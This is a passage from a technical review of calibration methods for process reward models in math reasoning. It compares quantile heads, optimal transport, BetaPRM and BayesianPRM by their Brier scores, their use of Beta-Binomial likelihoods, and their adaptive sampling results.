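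The figures for Llama-3.2-1B suggest that the baseline was poorly trained. On MATH500, its median prediction has an ECE of 0.384, and nearly all of its squared error comes from overestimates. Lowering the layer's constant terms would remove much of that error, and training on the pinball loss should have done so. The baseline's weighted quantile loss is 0.177. Predicting 0 at every quantile level would give a loss of half the average success rate across prefixes, which is below 0.177 unless that rate exceeds 35%. Llama-3.2-1B solves about 23% of MATH500 problems.

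### Training questions and mismatched scores

Both methods' MATH500 calibration figures cover all 500 questions in the calibration dataset, of which 80% were used for training and 20% for deciding when to stop training. Only the AIME figures measure how the methods perform on unseen questions.

The table compares these scores with those of the fine-tuned three-head model. It gives Brier scores averaged over the six policy models, all with the Qwen PRM.

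| Method | MATH500 before | MATH500 after | AIME before | AIME after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three fine-tuned heads (Park and colleagues) | 0.168 | 0.095 | 0.307 | 0.056 |
| Linear quantiles (Ma and colleagues) | 0.239 | 0.173 | 0.576 | 0.297 |
| Transport (Ma and colleagues) | 0.239 | 0.126 | 0.576 | 0.205 |

The AIME scores in the "before" columns differ by a factor of almost two. They should agree, because both groups used the unmodified Qwen PRM and Ma and colleagues used the calibration data that Park and colleagues had published. For Llama-3.2-1B, which almost never solves an AIME problem, the ECE is close to the PRM's average score. It is 0.24 in one paper and 0.57 in the other, so the two groups must have computed the scores differently or used different prefixes.

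Ma and colleagues also count 90 AIME problems, while Park and colleagues count 60. The contest has two 15-question tests a year, so 60 is right for 2024 and 2025. Perhaps the data include the 2025 problems twice. If each year supplies a similar number of prefixes, this duplication could raise an average Brier score by at most a third, which is too little to explain the gap.

The three fine-tuned heads have by far the lowest scores after calibration, but the starting points differ too much for the table to show which method is better. Transport's AIME scores are poor in any case. If the prefixes succeed about as often as the bare questions, the bound used earlier implies that always predicting failure would have an average Brier score of at most about 0.07 across the six models, and would beat transport on each of them. The 65.9% improvement is large because the uncalibrated scores were so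 bad.

Ma and colleagues' experiments support the narrower conclusion that the Qwen PRM's stored hidden states contain information about success that their linear baseline missed and a flexible curve recovered, even on unseen AIME problems. Unlike low-rank corrections, fitting a curve to these states leaves the PRM unchanged, so one pass supplies both the old score and the new curve. Testing whether the transport loss contributed anything would require a comparison with an equally flexible, monotonically increasing network trained on the pinball loss.

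Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* that optimal transport and quantile regression both mainly correct for a mismatch between policy models and do not explicitly account for the PRM's own errors on unfamiliar problems. Their main experiments include neither method, so they do not provide the missing test.

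## Reward models that learn from success counts

A success rate of 0.5 can come from 1 correct rollout out of 2 or from 8 out of 16. Quantile heads and the transport model of Ma and colleagues are trained on the rate alone, so they ignore how many rollouts produced it. Two methods from 2026 train on both the number of correct rollouts, K, and the total, N. BetaPRM (Li and colleagues, May) predicts a distribution for the success probability p. BayesianPRM (Qiao and colleagues, October) combines 20 estimates of p into one.

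### The same rate with different evidence

A Beta distribution describes an unknown number between 0 and 1. Its density at p is proportional to

p^(α − 1) · (1 − p)^(β − 1),

where α and β are positive numbers. Two other numbers describe the same distribution more readably. The mean is μ = α / (α + β), and the concentration, κ = α + β, measures how tightly the distribution clusters around the mean. The standard deviation is √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1)).

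Suppose every value of p is equally likely at first (α = β = 1). After K successes in N rollouts, the updated distribution is a Beta with α = 1 + K and β = 1 + N − K. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) derives this rule for prefixes, starting from any Beta distribution.

| Rollouts | α and β | κ | 0.1-quantile | 0.9-quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 correct | 2 and 2 | 4 | 0.196 | 0.804 |
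| 8 of 16 correct | 9 and 9 | 18 | 0.350 | 0.650 |

This calculation needs rollouts from the prefix being evaluated. A PRM has to give an estimate for new prefixes without rollouts, so BetaPRM learns to predict μ and κ from the text.

### The Beta-Binomial likelihood

BetaPRM produces two outputs at the marker after each step. It computes the first, μ, from the "Yes" and "No" logits, the same way an ordinary PRM computes its score. It computes the second, κ, by passing the hidden state through one additional linear layer and then a function that keeps the result positive.

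For training, Li and colleagues imagine that nature first draws p from the predicted Beta and then runs N rollouts that each succeed with probability p. The probability of seeing K successes is then

P(K) = C(N, K) · B(K + α, N − K + β) / B(α, β).

C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K of the N rollouts, and B is the Beta function, which makes the density integrate to 1. The loss is the negative logarithm of this Beta-Binomial likelihood.

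Two predictions can both have μ = 0.5 but differ in κ. With κ = 2, every p is equally likely, and so is every count from 0 to N. With an extremely large κ, p is almost certainly very close to 0.5.

| Observed count | Probability with κ = 2 | Probability with very large κ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| 8 of 16 | 0.059 | 0.196 |
| 16 of 16 | 0.059 | 0.000015 |

The confident prediction makes 1 success in 2 rollouts only 1.5 times as likely as the vague prediction does, and 8 successes in 16 rollouts 3.3 times as likely. If all 16 rollouts succeed, that result is almost 4,000 times less likely under the confident prediction than under the vague one.

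In Li and colleagues' training data, however, N is always 16, so the contrast between 2 and 16 rollouts never arises. The count is still useful there because the likelihood accounts for chance variation in rollout outcomes. If every p in a group is exactly 0.5, quantile heads trained on 16 rollouts per prefix would output 0.31 and 0.69 at the levels 0.1 and 0.9, because the measured rates vary by chance. The Beta-Binomial likelihood already includes this variation, so it is highest when κ is as large as possible, which puts every quantile at 0.5.

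A standard PRM trained on success rates is still trained to predict the average of p, despite the noise in the measured rate. Li and colleagues therefore also overstate the problem when they argue that ordinary training forces the model to fit that noise. As κ grows, the Beta-Binomial loss becomes N times the ordinary cross-entropy plus a constant, so a standard PRM is in effect a BetaPRM with infinite κ. BetaPRM adds an estimate of the spread around the average.

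### A penalty that brings noise back

The full loss has a second term, which for each prefix is

0.05 · |μ − K/N| · κ.

This term penalises a high concentration κ when the prediction μ misses the measured rate. Training treats μ as a constant in this term, so the term does not pull μ towards the noisy rate. The term can only push κ down, or has no effect if μ and the rate agree exactly, although Li and colleagues say that it encourages a high κ when the two agree.

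Even a perfect μ rarely equals K/N. If every p is 0.5, success rates from 16 rollouts differ from it by 0.098 on average, so the penalty constantly pushes κ down. Balanced against the likelihood, this gives a κ of about 20 instead of infinity, with a 0.1-quantile of 0.36 and a 0.9-quantile of 0.64. The gap between these quantiles is three quarters as wide as with quantile heads, so in this example the penalty restores most of the noise that the likelihood had removed.

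The penalty helped BetaPRM choose among solutions. When Li and colleagues removed it from the one model they tested, average accuracy on four benchmarks fell from 36.65% to 35.63%. A lower κ can help rank solutions even if it is not a calibrated measure of uncertainty.

### Reading quantiles from two numbers

Standard software can convert μ and κ into α and β and compute any quantile of that Beta distribution. The quantiles always lie between 0 and 1 and never cross. With μ = 0.5 and a target of 99%, the 0.1-quantile gives 22 samples if κ is 4 and 11 if κ is 18. Li and colleagues do not set budgets this way, and they do not report the quantiles' coverage or a Brier score.

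A Beta distribution limits the model to a fixed family of shapes. It can be bell-shaped, flat, lopsided or U-shaped, which is enough for many groups of prefixes. For the earlier list of ten success probabilities, a Beta with the same mean and variance has quantiles of 0.056, 0.428 and 0.885 at the three usual levels, close to the true values of 0.05, 0.35 and 0.85.

But a Beta cannot have two separate peaks between 0 and 1. In the earlier mixture, half the questions have p = 0.1 and half have p = 0.9, so the true 0.1-quantile is 0.1. The Beta that best fits counts from 16 rollouts has a 0.1-quantile of about 0.02, while quantile heads trained on the same rollouts would output 0.06. With unlimited rollouts, the heads would reach 0.1, but the Beta's assumed shape would keep its 0.1-quantile from rising above about 0.05.

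### Choosing one solution out of 16

Li and colleagues used problems that include images because VisualPRM400K-v1.1, the only public PRM dataset they know of that reports success counts, consists of such problems. The dataset has about 565,000 solutions with 3.2 million scored steps. They made two PRMs from each of four vision-language models, one trained with ordinary cross-entropy and the other with the BetaPRM loss. Each PRM chose among the same 16 solutions per problem, all generated by InternVL2.5-8B. The table shows how many percentage points each PRM added to the accuracy of a single attempt, averaged over four benchmarks.

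| Model used as PRM | Standard PRM | BetaPRM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-14B | 7.75 | 9.04 | 1.29 |
| InternVL3-8B | 7.00 | 8.46 | 1.46 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 4.58 | 7.95 | 3.37 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.45 | 9.11 | 2.66 |

BetaPRM was ahead in 15 of the 16 comparisons behind these averages and tied in the other. However, the OlympiadBench accuracies are consistent with a test of only 150 problems, so InternVL2.5-8B's four-point gain there amounts to six problems.

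The two PRMs also ranked solutions differently. The standard PRM used its average step score. For BetaPRM, Li and colleagues took the average μ and subtracted a penalty for the share of steps whose standard deviation exceeded a threshold. They picked the penalty's weight and the threshold from 15 combinations and don't mention using a separate set of problems to choose. If they chose using the benchmark results, the gains are somewhat inflated. They also give no result for ranking by μ alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from κ.

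Li and colleagues cite Park and colleagues, but none of their own experiments includes quantile heads. Their baselines are the standard PRM and the same models without PRM training.

### Stopping when one solution is ahead

IAS fixes the number of samples before the policy model writes anything. Li and colleagues' method, Adaptive Computation Allocation, starts with four solutions and then decides whether to continue. It gives each solution the score

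S = average of (μ − 0.5σ) over its steps,

where σ is the standard deviation of the predicted Beta at each step. It also gives each solution a range, S plus or minus 0.3 times the average σ. The program stops when the bottom of the best solution's range is above the top of every other range.

Suppose the best solution has an average μ of 0.85 and an average σ of 0.10. Its score is 0.80 and its range is 0.77 to 0.83. A rival with an average μ of 0.75 and the same σ has a range of 0.67 to 0.73, so the program stops. If the rival's average μ is 0.80, its range reaches 0.78 and the program continues.

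If the stopping test fails, the program selects the rival solution with the highest upper limit and finds its first step where μ − σ is below 0.3. If no step meets this condition, it chooses the step with the largest σ. It keeps the text before that step and has the policy model write four new continuations. The program repeats this process until the stopping test succeeds or there are 16 solutions in total.

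The rule compares solutions rather than final answers, so on an easy problem, two equally good solutions with the same correct answer can tie, and the program keeps sampling needlessly. The factor of 0.3 is also a chosen setting, so the ranges have no known probability of being right.

Even so, the method used 17% to 34% fewer tokens than always writing 16 solutions, across two PRMs and four benchmarks, and accuracy rose by 0.7 to 2.0 percentage points. The largest saving, 33.57%, was on MathVerse. Without the stopping test, accuracy was never higher than with 16 full solutions and was usually lower. Li and colleagues suggest that extra candidates can lead an imperfect PRM to select a wrong one. This is also a likely reason smaller beam searches helped the R1 models.

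Li and colleagues tested whether κ matters by running the same procedure with a standard PRM, using √(μ(1 − μ)) as its uncertainty. BetaPRM had higher accuracy in all eight comparisons and used fewer tokens in seven. They report fewer tokens in all eight, but the standard PRM used slightly fewer on OlympiadBench with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The standard PRM's uncertainty is BetaPRM's formula with κ set to zero, which makes every range much wider. With κ = 4, for example, BetaPRM's ranges are less than half as wide at the same μ. Adjusting the factor of 0.3 for the standard PRM would have made the test fairer.

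### Two sources of error

BetaPRM learns how often the policy model behind its training data succeeds. Qiao and colleagues ask what happens when someone uses the PRM with another policy model. Let r be the PRM's score, p₁ the success probability under the model that produced the labels, and p₂ the success probability under the model now in use. Then

r − p₂ = (r − p₁) + (p₁ − p₂).

Qiao and colleagues call the first part PRM uncertainty, which comes from too little data or imperfect training, and the second part policy uncertainty. If a PRM outputs 0.7 for a prefix from which the old model succeeds 80% of the time and the new model 30%, the total error of 0.4 is the sum of −0.1 from the PRM and 0.5 from the change of model.

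Qiao and colleagues first tested a PRM against labels from the original source. Its errors were centred on zero for new problems of a familiar kind, but were much larger on a geometry collection left out of training. When they measured success with a small model, InternVL2.5-2B, the PRM mostly overestimated its success.

### Twenty heads and a preference for low scores

BayesianPRM attaches 20 small networks, or heads, to the same hidden state. Unlike quantile heads, they all estimate the average success rate, and they train with cross-entropy. Each head also includes a random network that stays fixed during training. The head learns to compensate for this random network on familiar prefixes, but on unfamiliar ones the random networks can still make the 20 estimates differ. This disagreement is meant to show where the training data don't determine the success rate.

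Another network, called the belief network, sets the weight of each head for a given prefix. It trains on the 20% of problems that the heads did not train on, and it learns to give more weight to heads whose estimates make the observed counts likely. Qiao and colleagues describe this as a Bayesian update, but their settings favour those heads far more strongly than Bayes' rule would. Their formula for the ideal weights raises the likelihood to the power of 20, as if each prefix had 320 rollouts instead of 16. Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts succeed and two heads estimate 0.25 and 0.35. Bayes' rule favours the first head by a factor of 1.45, and raising the likelihood to the power of 20 increases that factor to about 1,700.

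The last step shifts weight towards the heads with low estimates. It multiplies each head's weight by exp(−r / 0.05), where r is that head's estimate, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If three heads start with equal weights and output 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, their weighted average falls from 0.60 to 0.51.

Qiao and colleagues intend this step to correct for a change of policy model, but it uses no information about the new model. If all the heads output 0.6, the result remains 0.6, whether the new model succeeds from that prefix 60% of the time or never. The size of the correction depends on how much the heads disagree, which reflects the PRM's uncertainty. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that the best correction strength varies between datasets and policy models and has to be set by hand.

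### How the methods compare

The main tests use InternVL3-8B as the policy model, with 16 rollouts from each of 1,000 prefixes per benchmark. The heads, the standard PRM and BetaPRM all train on the original labels in VisualPRM400K-v1.1, which came from the older InternVL2.5 models.

An appendix adds quantile heads. These need data from the policy model in use, so Qiao and colleagues set aside 20% of the training problems as a calibration set and relabelled them with rollouts from InternVL3-8B. They used this set both to fine-tune a standard PRM with three quantile heads and to train BayesianPRM's belief network. They left out optimal transport because its code was not public. The table gives averages over four benchmarks.

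| Method | Relabelled calibration set | Brier score | ECE | Best-of-16 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PRM | no | 0.209 | 0.257 | 54.96% |
| BetaPRM | no | 0.225 | 0.286 | 55.65% |
| BayesianPRM | no | 0.173 | 0.186 | 56.50% |
| Isotonic regression | yes | 0.237 | 0.280 | 55.09% |
| Quantile heads | yes | 0.167 | 0.187 | 56.01% |
| BayesianPRM | yes | 0.123 | 0.126 | 56.75% |

BetaPRM chose better solutions than the standard PRM, but its probabilities were slightly less accurate. The same was true when Qiao and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-8B as the policy model. Its advantage in choosing solutions was 0.7 percentage points, smaller than in Li and colleagues' own tests.

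With the same calibration set, BayesianPRM beat the quantile heads on all four benchmarks in both calibration and best-of-16 accuracy. Much of its lead came from relabelling the problems used to train the belief network. Without relabelling, its Brier score was 0.173, slightly worse than the quantile heads' 0.167. With relabelling, it fell to 0.123.

The comparison does not isolate the quantile loss either. Unlike the quantile model, BayesianPRM has 20 two-layer heads, a belief network and a shift towards low scores. Its strength settings also gave the best average accuracy of those Qiao and colleagues tried on the same four benchmarks. As in earlier comparisons, the Brier score favours an estimate of the mean over the median, and Qiao and colleagues do not say which of the three quantile heads they scored. Without the relabelled data, an ensemble of 20 equally weighted ordinary heads reached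 55.35%, only 0.4 points above the standard PRM, so the weighting contributes more than the number of heads.

Qiao and colleagues also ran IAS with a limit of 16 samples. BayesianPRM reached 56.14% accuracy and the quantile heads 55.50%, but the results do not include how many samples each method used. The quantile heads may have been less accurate because they requested fewer samples.

### Do quantile heads address only the policy model?

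In their overview of methods, Qiao and colleagues say that quantile heads handle only policy uncertainty. But Park and colleagues introduced the quantile loss to account for limited data and model capacity, which count as PRM uncertainty under Qiao and colleagues' definition.

The confusion may arise because Park and colleagues' method has two parts. Fine-tuning on rollouts from the policy model in use removes the difference between p₁ and p₂, and would do so with cross-entropy too. The quantile loss deals with the remaining error. Qiao and colleagues' measurements of average error mostly test the fine-tuning. They do not show how often p falls below the 0.1 head's output, which would test the quantile loss.

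Their own results also include a case without policy uncertainty. The quantile heads were fine-tuned on rollouts from InternVL3-8B and tested on the same model, so p₁ and p₂ are equal. Under Qiao and colleagues' definition, all the error except rollout noise is then PRM uncertainty. Yet overestimates make up 90% of the quantile heads' Brier score. Since the policy model did not change, these overestimates must have another cause, possibly the shift from the training problems to harder benchmarks.

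The overview is also inconsistent in crediting BetaPRM with handling PRM uncertainty. BetaPRM's κ and the gap between quantile heads both measure roughly the variation in p among prefixes that the PRM cannot distinguish. BetaPRM accounts for rollout noise and assumes a shape for the distribution of p, but it too produces a single fitted distribution and does not measure how much that distribution would change with different training data.

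Qiao and colleagues are right that quantile heads represent this last kind of uncertainty poorly. Of these designs, only BayesianPRM's ensemble is meant to measure it, through how much its heads' estimates differ. The method then averages the 20 estimates into one score, and Qiao and colleagues do not test whether the estimates differ more on prefixes where that score is wrong.
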